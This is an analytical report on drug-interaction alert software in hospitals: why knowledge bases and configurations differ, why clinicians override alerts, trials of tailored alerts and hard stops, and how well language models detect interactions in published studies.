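Knowledge base publishers decide which drug pairs to include and how severe to rate each interaction, and they don't always agree. For example, Stockley's recommends precautions on theoretical grounds for amitriptyline and ivabradine, two of the drugs in Chloe Burgess's case, but the British National Formulary does not list the pair. A publisher that requires clinical evidence before listing an interaction could reasonably leave it out.

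False alerts in the pharmacy test suggest other reasons why systems disagree. Two systems warned against taking pravastatin with the blood thinner warfarin. Several related cholesterol drugs interact with warfarin, but pravastatin is not known to, so these systems had probably given the whole class the same grade. Three systems warned that the antibiotic amoxicillin could interfere with a contraceptive pill, although official guidance had dropped this advice in January 2011, more than a year and a half before the test. If a knowledge base is slow to remove outdated interactions, it may also lack newly identified ones.

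At American hospitals, configuration seems to matter more. Co and colleagues ran one version of the Leapfrog test on Medi-Span with every alert turned on, before any hospital had adjusted it. Medi-Span flagged 100% of the interactions, compared with an average of 78.0% at the hospitals that used it. Its overall score was 94%, compared with 65.7% for those hospitals.

Hospitals can set Medi-Span to show only interactions that meet a minimum severity or level of documentation. Some have also moved interactions from "severe" to "moderate" to refine which alerts appear. As a result, two hospitals with the same software and knowledge base can handle alerts for clarithromycin with digoxin differently. In one hospital group, 16 hospitals shared a record system and knowledge base, but their overall scores in 2024 ranged from 26% to 89%.

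By contrast, the choice of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores among Medi-Span hospitals. It explained 9.9% in Classen and colleagues' 2020 paper, which covered hospitals with many different knowledge bases.

Some of the researchers who compared Medi-Span with its hospital versions work for its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, which has an interest in showing that the product works and that the gaps arise elsewhere. But the wide differences between hospitals with identical products support the researchers' conclusion. A perfect interaction score with every alert turned on does not mean hospitals should use that setting, because clinicians would also see every trivial alert.

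Hospitals did better than Medi-Span in one part of the comparison, averaging 95.3% on orders that gave a drug by a dangerous route, while Medi-Span flagged only 50%. Some hospitals prevent these errors without an alert by removing the dangerous option from the ordering menu. For example, they let doctors order the cancer drug vincristine only for injection into a vein, because injecting it into the fluid around the spine can kill. Removing options works less well for interactions, because each drug in a dangerous pair may be safe without the other.

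All twelve combinations in the pharmacy test were pairs, and the examples of interactions in Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) are also pairs. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system would flag a danger that arises only when three drugs are combined, like the one in Burgess's case.

### Does a higher score mean fewer injuries?

The main evidence that hospitals with higher Leapfrog scores have fewer preventable injuries from medicines comes from a 2013 study by Leung and colleagues. According to Co and colleagues, the study found 43% fewer of these injuries for every 5% increase in a hospital's score.

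An effect that large is hard to believe if alerts alone are supposed to have caused it. Taking the 5% to mean five percentage points, the rise in the national average between 2009 and 2018 would have reduced preventable injuries by about 73%:

$$1 - 0.57^{(65.6-53.9)/5} \approx 0.73$$

Yet Classen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that medication safety problems were still unacceptably common despite the spread of electronic records. A more likely explanation is that hospitals with good alerts also do other things well, such as employing enough pharmacists or keeping accurate medication lists. Leapfrog scores correlate with other public measures of hospital quality, which fits this explanation.

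The test also gives credit when an alert appears, whether or not a doctor would act on it. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, was cautious about what better scores mean in practice, saying in Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* that "hopefully" the systems were also catching errors that could harm patients. Better alerts probably prevent some injuries, but the 43% figure is not a sound basis for estimating how many.

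### Can hospitals tune their systems to the test?

Hospitals have a reason to cheat on Leapfrog's test because the result counts towards their public safety grade, and they administer the test themselves. To prevent cheating, Leapfrog generates a slightly different test for each hospital from a larger bank of questions and includes harmless orders that should not produce an alert. If a hospital reports too many alerts for these orders, Leapfrog publishes its result as incomplete and makes it wait 120 days to try again. In the years up to 2018, fewer than 1% of hospitals were disqualified each year for reporting too many such alerts or for exceeding the six-hour time limit.

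These rules make it hard to pass by turning on every alert or inventing results, but a hospital can still concentrate on the kinds of interaction the test is likely to include. Leapfrog Group's guidance gives examples, such as the muscle relaxant tizanidine with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and refers hospitals to a published list of high-priority interactions.

Tuning of this kind can be good for patients. An alert for tizanidine with ciprofloxacin protects anyone who is prescribed both, even if the hospital turned it on only to raise its score. But the score may then overstate how well the system handles dangerous pairs that neither the guidance nor the list mentions. Hospitals tend to score higher if they have taken the test before, which could mean that their systems have become safer in general or that they have learned what the test covers. A hospital could find out which by having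 its pharmacists enter dangerous pairs from outside the guidance and comparing the result with its official score.

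## Why do clinicians dismiss the alerts that do appear, and can better alerts help?

Clinicians override about four in five interaction alerts, often because the alert doesn't apply to the patient they are treating. Better-chosen alerts can help. In a Dutch trial, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when alerts were tailored to intensive care. But most remedies work by showing fewer alerts, so clinicians have only the absence of an alert to go on for more of their orders.

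### How a doctor can ignore alerts and still rely on them

The English prescribers whom Alshahrani and colleagues interviewed dismissed alerts without thinking, yet they expected the system to catch their errors. A doctor can learn both habits from the same system. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, if she dismissed every alert, she would be correct in roughly 11 of 12 cases, and if she trusted every order without an alert, she would be correct in 891 of 892. She will rarely find out which decisions were wrong.

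*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled published studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Differences in how researchers count overrides probably explain part of that range. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used computer logs from a Seoul emergency department and found that doctors overrode 63.8% of all medication alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined the patient records behind 382 alerts from the same department. The logs listed 182 of these alerts as accepted, but the records showed that in at least 155 of those cases doctors had gone ahead anyway,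 often by ordering the same medicine again later. Park's team studied frequently overridden alerts and left out interaction alerts, so their overall override rate of 92.9% isn't typical. But logs could also miss overrides of interaction alerts in the same way.

### Why prescribers in Leuven overrode 88% of the most serious alerts

University Hospitals Leuven, a Belgian teaching hospital with 1,995 beds, sorts drug interactions into three grades. Prescribers can override a "very severe" alert only by typing a reason and confirming it with a password. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, analysed these alerts from January 2019 to January 2021. The system showed 38,409 of them, fewer than one per 100 prescriptions, and prescribers overrode 88.2%.

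Almost half of the alerts were for combining one of the newer blood-thinning tablets, such as apixaban, with another blood thinner, usually an injected heparin. Giving both at once can cause fatal bleeding, but hospital doctors often switch patients from one to the other, especially around operations. The software gave an alert if they had ordered the two drugs within seven days of each other. A poster by Van De Sijpe, Walgraeve and colleagues (2024), *Impact of Tailored Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, shows a patient who has injections on Monday and Tuesday and tablets on Wednesday and Thursday. The alert appears even though the doctor has made the switch correctly. Prescribers overrode 92.2% of the alerts for this combination, most often giving the reason "no concurrent therapy".

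Another third of the alerts were for pairs of drugs that both lengthen the QT interval, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. The software didn't use heart tracings, so it gave these alerts even when a patient's latest tracing was normal.

Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and recommended a change or further monitoring in 453 cases (3.2%). In 88 of the blood-thinner cases, the patient was due to receive both drugs, although the prescriber had typed that there was no concurrent therapy. Doctors accepted all 88 recommendations. Van De Sijpe and colleagues consider these cases strong evidence of alert fatigue, because prescribers had entered their usual reason for overriding even though it was false. Some doctors may instead have meant to stop the first drug and forgotten.

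Comparing different alerts gives better evidence of fatigue than the overall override rate does.

| Combination | Alerts | Share overridden | Reviewed overrides that led to a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer blood thinner with another blood thinner | 19,143 | 92.2% | 1.1% |
| Two drugs that lengthen the QT interval | 12,227 | 83.6% | 3.7% |
| Simvastatin or atorvastatin with clarithromycin or a related antibiotic | 1,287 | 86.6% | 12.6% |
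| Valproic acid (for epilepsy) with a carbapenem antibiotic | 280 | 88.9% | 15.9% |

Prescribers overrode the statin alert almost as often as the blood-thinner alert, although pharmacists were about twelve times as likely to step in afterwards. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that similar override rates for different types of alert are a sign of fatigue, because they suggest people aren't distinguishing relevant warnings from irrelevant ones. They examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which was based on the number of alerts. They propose looking instead for a sustained fall in appropriate responses over time. The Leuven study didn't track this, so it can't show that prescribers used to pay more attention.

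The Leuven figures allow a rough estimate of what share of necessary alerts prescribers overrode, if an alert counts as necessary when the prescriber accepted it or a pharmacist later made a recommendation. Out of 1,000 statin alerts, prescribers accepted 134 and overrode 866, and about 109 of those overrides would have led to a recommendation. Prescribers therefore overrode 109 of 243 necessary alerts, or 45%. For all very severe alerts together, the share is about 19%.

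These estimates assume that the overrides the pharmacists reviewed were typical. They also treat every accepted alert as necessary, which probably makes prescribers look more attentive than they were. On the other hand, a pharmacist's recommendation doesn't mean the patient would have been harmed, and some doctors may have dealt with the danger after overriding the alert but before the pharmacist reviewed it.

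### Are most overrides appropriate?

An override is appropriate if continuing with the order was right for that patient. For example, the interaction might not apply, or the patient might need both drugs and be under close monitoring. Researchers usually judge this by having clinicians check the patient's record against agreed criteria. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides* (2018), Wong, Amato and colleagues judged 82% of overrides in intensive care appropriate. Two other studies that Van De Sijpe and colleagues cite found 62% and 45%.

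The Leuven figure, 96.8%, is higher partly because an override counted as appropriate whenever the pharmacist made no recommendation. Pharmacists had the equivalent of half a full-time post for this review and other prescription checks, so they may have let some questionable overrides pass.

Reviewers who look more closely may still disagree with each other. In Seoul, a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse assessed the 382 alerts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 on whether the alerts were relevant and only 0.28 on whether the doctors had responded appropriately. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

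Even if the judgements are right, a high share of appropriate responses doesn't mean doctors are reading the alerts. The Seoul reviewers judged 92.4% of responses appropriate. But they also judged 354 of the 382 alerts irrelevant, so a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have responded appropriately to about 92.7% of them. The 28 relevant alerts are a better test of attention, and doctors responded inappropriately to 15 of those.

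Direct observation also suggests that many alerts go unread. In *Evaluation of hospital-wide computerised decision support in an intensive care unit*, Santucci, Day and Baysari shadowed 20 doctors in Sydney. The doctors read fewer than half of the 166 alerts that appeared and changed an order in response to only four.

In Yoo and colleagues' study, trainees overrode 64.2% of alerts and senior doctors overrode 55.9%, even though experienced doctors might be expected to override more because they already know about the dangers.

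### When does it help to switch alerts off?

Hospitals often respond to irrelevant alerts by switching some of them off. AMIA's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025), guidance from an American medical informatics association, recommends limiting interaction alerts to severe risks and suppressing them for medicines in the same order set (a ready-made group of orders). Fear of alert fatigue is one reason hospitals leave off checks like the one missing when Paula Hughes received a double dose of paracetamol.

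An alert can be useful even if prescribers nearly always override it. In Leuven, prescribers accepted 7.8% of the blood-thinner alerts, about 1,500 in two years. If only one in ten of those prevented a real double treatment, switching off the alert would have removed a safeguard from about 150 dangerous orders.

The argument for switching off some alerts is that clinicians will pay more attention to the rest. Suppose a system flags 90% of dangerous orders, but prescribers override 45% of its correct alerts, as in the estimate for statins. The hospital then removes many alerts, which lowers sensitivity to 70%. Each row of the table shows what would happen to 1,000 dangerous orders if prescribers missed 77.8% of those without an alert, as the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment did.

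| | Missed despite an alert | Missed with no alert | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 405 | 78 | 483 |
| Fewer alerts, same attention | 315 | 233 | 548 |
| Fewer alerts, prescribers override only 8.3% of correct ones | 58 | 233 | 291 |

If attention recovers to the students' level, prescribers miss far fewer dangerous orders in total, even though three times as many get through without an alert. If attention doesn't recover, the change does harm. When it does recover, orders without an alert account for 80% of the remaining misses, up from 16%, so a hospital that has fixed its alert fatigue would have more reason to worry about clinicians relying on alerts.

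Ray and colleagues point out that prescribers may override interaction alerts because they underestimate the danger, rather than because of alert fatigue. If so, explaining the severity more clearly may work better than showing fewer alerts, which could hide real dangers.

Better information about the patient can improve positive predictive value without sacrificing sensitivity, unlike a higher severity threshold, because it lets the software distinguish a real duplicate treatment from a switch between drugs. Most studies of these remedies measure alerts and overrides. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of 44 studies assessed what happened to patients.

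### Severity grades and lists of the worst interactions

If clinicians can't attend to every alert, one remedy is to make the most serious ones stand out. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) worked on how to choose these interactions in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*. In Leuven, a group of doctors and pharmacists reviewed the interactions that a commercial knowledge base graded as serious and reclassified them. Only 64 drug combinations triggered very severe alerts during the study, and prescribers still overrode 88.2% of these alerts.

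Van De Sijpe and colleagues cite an American study of high-priority alerts that found almost the same override rate, 87.3%, for the most severe grade. More than half of the alerts in that study were for combining the anti-nausea drug ondansetron with another drug that lengthens the QT interval, and clinicians overrode 96.5% of those. Even a short list of interactions can produce many irrelevant alerts if it includes one very common combination. The severity grade also describes the worst harm a combination can cause, which may be unlikely in a particular patient.

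Grading can make the absence of a pop-up harder to interpret. Leuven's software shows the lowest-grade interactions only in an information bar, which a prescriber can ignore. A doctor who has learned to look for pop-ups may think there is no interaction when the software has listed one.

### Alerts that take account of timing and test results

Leuven has since replaced its fixed 14-day window with intervals tailored to particular interactions. Muylle, Gentens and colleagues (2021) had tested this approach along with other changes, and Van De Sijpe and colleagues report that alert acceptance rose from 6.3% to 25.5%. The improvement can't be credited to timing alone, because Muylle's team also redesigned the alerts, used information about the patient, and had all alerts followed up in real time. They also added 67 interactions to the knowledge base, which shows that a hospital can make alerts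 more relevant without simply removing them. Even with all these changes, prescribers did not accept about three-quarters of the alerts.

Van De Sijpe and colleagues report that the algorithms in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (2021), by Chou, Boyce and colleagues, used patient information to cut the number of interaction alerts by more than half. Their own survey of 173 Leuven doctors suggests that prescribers would welcome more relevant alerts. Of those who answered the question, 36% named the blood-thinner alert as the least useful, while 31% named it as the most useful. Both opinions make sense for an alert that is usually irrelevant but occasionally prevents a serious bleed. Of the doctors surveyed, 88% found the system at least moderately useful. But only about one in ten of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested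 in the alerts.

A tailored check has the drawback of depending on more data. If someone records the wrong stop date for a drug, the software may treat a dangerous overlap as a safe switch. The interval between drugs also has to suit the medicines involved, because some, such as amiodarone, stay in the body for weeks after the last dose. Test results can also be missing. In Leuven, pharmacists sometimes intervened because nobody had recorded a QT measurement while the patient was taking both drugs. A rule that treated a missing measurement as normal would have suppressed the alert for those patients.

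### What happened when the software blocked the order

A hospital can also make an alert much harder to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with warfarin and the antibiotic co-trimoxazole, a combination that greatly increases the risk of bleeding. From August 2006, they randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a "nearly hard stop" or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the nearly hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

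The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the hard stop would obviously work, so withholding it from some patients would be unethical. After six months the board halted the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received a drug they needed in time. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, but none came to harm.

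The hard stop prevented about 85 more orders than usual practice, or roughly 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether that benefit outweighed the harm from delays depends on how many of the patients whose orders were prevented would otherwise have bled, but the main outcome measured only what clinicians ordered. A harmful delay could even have counted as a success, since a clinician who gave up on a necessary drug also did not reorder it.

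Hard stops make more sense when patients almost never need the combination. Around 300 patients a year at the Philadelphia hospitals still received both warfarin and co-trimoxazole, sometimes for good reason. A hard stop may also increase reliance, because a doctor who is used to the software blocking dangerous orders has more reason to assume that an unblocked order is safe. The trial's main outcome could not measure any such increase, because it covered only orders that triggered the intervention.

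### The Dutch intensive-care trial

The strongest evidence for showing fewer alerts comes from nine intensive care units in the Netherlands. A panel of intensive-care doctors and hospital pharmacists decided which interactions were clinically relevant in intensive care, where staff monitor patients continuously. They counted an interaction as relevant if doctors should always avoid it or if it required more than standard monitoring (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*). They judged 40% of the interactions they assessed not relevant (Bakker, 2023, *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care*).

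The units switched to the tailored alerts one at a time, a month apart, in random order (a stepped-wedge trial), so researchers could compare each unit with itself before the change and with units that had not yet switched. The results, published in 2024, covered 9,887 patients. Patients received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with tailored alerts, compared with 35.6 without them. The raw difference was 26%, but after adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers estimated a reduction of 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Bakker's thesis also reports better monitoring and shorter stays in intensive care.

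Several changes could have contributed to the 12% improvement, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing irrelevant alerts alone. Five of the nine units had alerts removed, but the other four had no interaction alerts before the trial and were given a selected set. All nine also received training and reports on how often their patients received interacting drugs.

The researchers chose the stepped-wedge design partly because they considered it unethical to withhold alerts from doctors who were used to them. They worried that this could endanger patients, as Lyell and colleagues' experiment suggests it might. However, they switched off the alerts that the panel considered irrelevant. The main outcome counted only high-risk combinations, so it can't show whether doctors became less careful about the others.

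The panel judged some of those other combinations acceptable in intensive care because staff would notice a problem quickly. The same combinations may be more dangerous on an ordinary ward, where patients are monitored less. A ward doctor who continues the prescription should not assume it is safe because no alert appeared in intensive care.

### Machine-learning filters

Newer systems use machine learning to decide which alerts to show. AHRQ PSNet's *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts* summarises a study at an academic medical centre, where such a filter could have cut the number of alerts by 54%. That figure alone doesn't show whether the filter would also have removed important alerts.

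*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a 2026 article, describes more dramatic results at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware, a commercial machine-learning system, produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older software. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. The eightfold increase must be a rate per alert, unless doctors had changed fewer than one order for every 800 of the older alerts. If it is a rate per alert, MedAware would prompt only about 8% as many changes in total. Many of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, but a hospital would need to check this before replacing its older alerts.

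Adding such a system to the existing software is less risky, and it can catch dangerous orders that would otherwise go through without a warning. At two medical centres in Boston, the older software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts, and reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample clinically valid.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) raises the problem that a filter trained on clinicians' responses can reproduce their mistakes. A filter trained only on Leuven's overrides might suppress the statin alerts along with the blood-thinner alerts, although pharmacists found problems with the statin overrides far more often. This would be worse than ordinary alert fatigue, because even an attentive doctor would not see the warning.

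Another approach is to have pharmacists filter the alerts. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) presents a system that sends its alerts to pharmacists, who decide which ones to raise with the doctor. The system's positive predictive value ranged from 13.6% to 57.1%, and its developers accept these values in order to detect more problems. In an earlier study they cite, filtering by pharmacists raised positive predictive value from 20.1% to 71%.

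This arrangement spares doctors most of the irrelevant alerts without discarding the rest, but doctors can come to rely on the pharmacists instead. A doctor who hears nothing can't tell whether a pharmacist has approved the order or hasn't looked at it yet. Leuven's pharmacists reviewed overrides every day except Sunday, so if a doctor wrongly overrode an alert on a Saturday night, the patient could receive both drugs for more than a day before a pharmacist checked.

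## How well do AI models find drug interactions?

Recent language models find most of the dangerous interactions in tests, but they also produce many false alarms. In a test with 500 dental cases, GPT-5 recognised 98% of the interactions that called for action and wrongly flagged about 43% of the cases that had none. Much of the published research covers older models that did far worse, and few studies compare a model with the alerts it might replace.

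### How a language model's check differs from a lookup

A language model is an AI system that generates text from patterns it learned in training. To check a prescription, someone gives it a list of medicines or a whole patient record and asks what is dangerous. The model doesn't look anything up unless its developers have connected it to a database.

This lets a model avoid some of the limits of ordinary software. It can read a medicine typed as free text, take a kidney test into account, or notice that one drug stopped before another started. In principle, it could also identify a danger from three drugs taken together, such as the combination that killed Chloe Burgess.

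There is some evidence that models use the patient's details. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tests models on 5,001 prescriptions whose safety depends on the patient, and its developers' own models lost their gains when those details were removed or shuffled. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 declined a request for oxycodone because the patient's record listed buprenorphine, an opioid that can block oxycodone's effect. But *RxEval* (2026) describes cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored a documented allergy or a current medicine. Conventional software doesn't skip coded medicines on the patient's list, although it may have no information about some of them.

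Unlike a lookup, a model may also give different results when it checks the same record again. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran a model ten times on the same patient records. If the first run found no problem in a record, another run had only a 63% chance of finding none. The wording of a case can also affect a model's performance. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found that every model performed worse when they changed details of medical cases that should not have affected the advice.

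A model's coverage is hard to audit because one correct answer doesn't guarantee the next. A pharmacist can search a knowledge base for clarithromycin with digoxin and see whether the pair is there. But to be 95% confident that a model catches a particular pair at least 99% of the time, a hospital would have to ask about it roughly 300 times without a miss, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Testing all 500,000 or so possible pairs among 1,000 medicines this way would take about 150 million queries.

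The hospital would also have to repeat the audit whenever the developer changed the model, and might not know when that happened. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) could not confirm that the underlying version of GPT-5 stayed the same during their two-week test.

### Tests against interaction databases

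Early results were poor. In *RxSafeBench* (2025), GPT-4 scored highest among the proprietary models on drug interactions, with 30% of its answers correct. Each question offered three medicines, so random guessing would have been right about a third of the time if each had one correct answer.

In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested three models that were already old or small, including GPT-4o-mini. The models had to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six medicines. They succeeded in 69% to 80% of cases, compared with the 7% to 17% expected from guessing. Every list contained an interaction, so the task could not measure false alarms. It also did not test whether the models would recognise a danger that arises only when three drugs are combined.

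GPT-5 has done better at finding interactions. In the dental study, which Ceylan and colleagues cite, Tayeb and colleagues compared it with a panel of experienced oral surgeons. GPT-5's specificity, the share of safe cases it did not flag, was only 56.7%. If the same rates held in the earlier example of 1,000 orders, 10 of them dangerous, GPT-5 would catch all or nearly all of the dangerous ones and give about 429 false alarms, compared with 99 from the conventional system.

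Ceylan's team found even more alerts of doubtful value in intensive care. They gave GPT-5 the medicine lists of 101 patients in Turkey and asked it to list only major or contraindicated interactions. They compared its answers with those of the interaction checker in UpToDate, a medical reference that many hospitals use.

| UpToDate's grade for the interaction | GPT-5 alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
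| Major or contraindicated | 80 | 11% |
| Less serious | 297 | 41% |
| Not listed | 349 | 48% |
| Total | 726 | 100% |

GPT-5 also missed 25 of the interactions that UpToDate graded as major and caught 59, or about 70%. The paper's headline sensitivity of 69.8% is similar, but it instead measures how often GPT-5 labeled an interaction "major" rather than "contraindicated" when UpToDate did. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It reports that 84 of the 101 patients had a serious interaction according to UpToDate, but that the median number of interactions per patient was zero.

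The researchers gave GPT-5 no doses, test results or diagnoses, so it couldn't use its main advantage over a lookup. They also excluded deliberate combinations, such as two drugs for high blood pressure, from the interactions they counted in UpToDate. They didn't tell GPT-5 to do the same, which may explain some of the 349 unlisted alerts.

An unlisted alert isn't necessarily wrong either, since knowledge bases disagree, and Ceylan and colleagues did not have experts judge the disputed alerts. A warning about amitriptyline with ivabradine would count as correct against Stockley's but as a false alarm against the British National Formulary. A model that scored perfectly against one knowledge base would have reproduced its gaps. The problem affects much of this research, since *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* lists databases such as Lexicomp among the usual reference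 standards.

### Reviewing whole prescriptions

Other researchers have asked models to find any problem with a patient's medicines and had clinicians judge the results. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, wrote 40 fictional hospital cases containing 91 errors, based on real ones from a Singapore hospital. Normand's team used the real records of 277 patients in north-west England. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, used 213 prescriptions from a Chinese hospital and gave their model the medicines' package inserts.

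| Study | Model working alone | Who judged the answers | Problems found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Panel of pharmacists and doctors | 51% of errors | 65% of the problems it reported |
| Normand and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | One clinician, who saw the model's answer | 100% of patients with a problem | 17% of patients without one |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B with package inserts | Senior pharmacists, who did not see the model's answers | 100% of faulty prescriptions | 10% of sound ones |

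The two perfect scores are weak evidence that the models can find drug interactions. None of the 62 faulty prescriptions in the Chinese study contained a clinically significant drug interaction, so the result doesn't show whether the model can find one. In the English study, the clinician read the model's answer before deciding what was wrong with the patient's medicines, so the clinician might have missed the same problems as the model. If the model and clinician both missed a patient's only problem, the study would have counted that patient as having none.

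The English model was also much better at detecting problems than at working out what to do about them. It got everything right, including the recommended action, for 130 of the 277 patients (47%). In one case it recognised the interaction between methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, and an anti-inflammatory painkiller. It then recommended withholding the methotrexate, although this could have caused a serious disease to flare up. The clinician would have asked the patient's specialist first.

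Ong's study also tested the model as an assistant. Six pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's help, but with so few pharmacists, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). With the model's help, they found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about one and a half times the share they found alone. However, they found only 43% of the wrong doses with its help, compared with 52% alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so a current one could probably help more than these figures suggest.

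*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compared a language model that had its own drug knowledge base with conventional rule-based software and a senior pharmacist. On real hospital prescriptions, the model found 70.3% of errors, the rule-based software 67.6%, and the pharmacist 45.9%. These percentages fit a total of 37 errors, which would mean the model found only one more than the software. The comparison also favours the model, because the same pharmacist set the reference standard in a second review, with help from the model's knowledge base. Errors that the knowledge base didn't cover were therefore less likely to be counted.

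### Dangers missing from a good answer

When a conventional check misses an interaction, the doctor sees no alert, but a language model that misses one may still write a page of sensible advice about the patient's other medicines. In 28 of the 206 English patients who had a problem, everything the model flagged was correct, but it missed something else that the clinician found.

Wu and colleagues measured such omissions across medicine. They took 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered them to protect patients' identities. Panels of doctors rated how much harm would follow from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions. Twenty language models and four clinical AI tools then wrote advice on the cases, and a separate AI system compared the advice with the doctors' ratings.

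AI models made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, and Wu and colleagues note that a trusted answer looks the same whether it is incomplete or comprehensive. Even the worst model did better than giving no advice, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

These figures include more than missed interactions. Many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor, and the grading system often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. But the same pattern appeared in *IatroBench* (2026), where all six models scored worse for omissions than for harmful advice. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful advice, where zero means no harm. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, 0.79, though Opus also graded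 the answers.

An answer that lists only some of the dangers may be more misleading than a blank screen, because it makes the check look thorough. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment were in a similar position, because whenever an alert was missing, they saw a false alert about another medicine.

### Connecting a model to a drug database

A weak model can find many more interactions when it retrieves passages from a drug reference and uses them in its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *DART* (2025), the small model Llama-3.1-8B found 23% of interactions unaided and 84% when researchers gave it summaries of official Italian drug documents.

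Stronger models may gain less from retrieval. It improved the accuracy of four of the five models that Ong and colleagues tested, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. The researchers suggest that the retrieved text may have been irrelevant or may have conflicted with what the model had learned in training. But the four clinical tools in Wu and colleagues' study all retrieve medical sources, and they had the lowest rates of severe error. Their developers had also tailored them to medical questions in other ways, so retrieval may be only part of the reason.

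A database is most useful for correcting facts. The English model had no drug reference, and it made three different mistakes about Monomil XL, a brand of the heart medicine isosorbide mononitrate. For one patient, its answer implied that the tablets contained clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots. A drug dictionary would have prevented that mistake, which is the kind that can create a false interaction or hide a real one. But factual errors made up only 14% of the model's 178 failures. Most of the others came from applying correct pharmacology wrongly to the patient or the practicalities of treatment, which a database wouldn't fix.

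A model's connection to a drug database can also fail. *MedAI* (2025) examines TxAgent, an AI system that answers treatment questions by calling on drug databases. TxAgent sometimes chose the wrong tool, sent requests in the wrong format, or got back something other than what it needed. If a model then answers from memory, the doctor may believe the answer came from the database, which would be a silent failure like those in conventional software.

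Liu and colleagues designed their system to prevent this. It matches each medicine to its package insert by drug code, and if there is no match, it prompts the pharmacist to check that medicine by hand. Adding the inserts reduced the share of prescriptions for which the model's output contained a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%. A wrong code could still retrieve the wrong insert, much as the VA's wrong numbers made its software check the wrong drugs.

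According to a review cited in *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, models on their own do well on common interactions but fail on rare ones and on guidance published after their training. Retrieving information from an up-to-date database should solve the problem with newer guidance. It will help less with rare interactions, because the database is most likely to lack those.

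### What AI tools in use may decide

Most tools doctors use only give advice. A doctor types a question into a clinical AI tool like those Wu and colleagues tested, reads the answer and writes the prescription. Unlike an alert system, such a tool may never receive the order, and a doctor who doesn't suspect an interaction may not ask about it.

Other tools work inside the patient record. Normand and colleagues describe a trial of one such tool, a "safety net" based on GPT-4o, covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with access to it made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but patient-reported outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers detected no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

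Utah is testing a system that can renew prescriptions without a doctor. The company Doctronic runs it under a state waiver. A patient selects a medicine they have taken before, and a chatbot asks about their health and confirms the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor.

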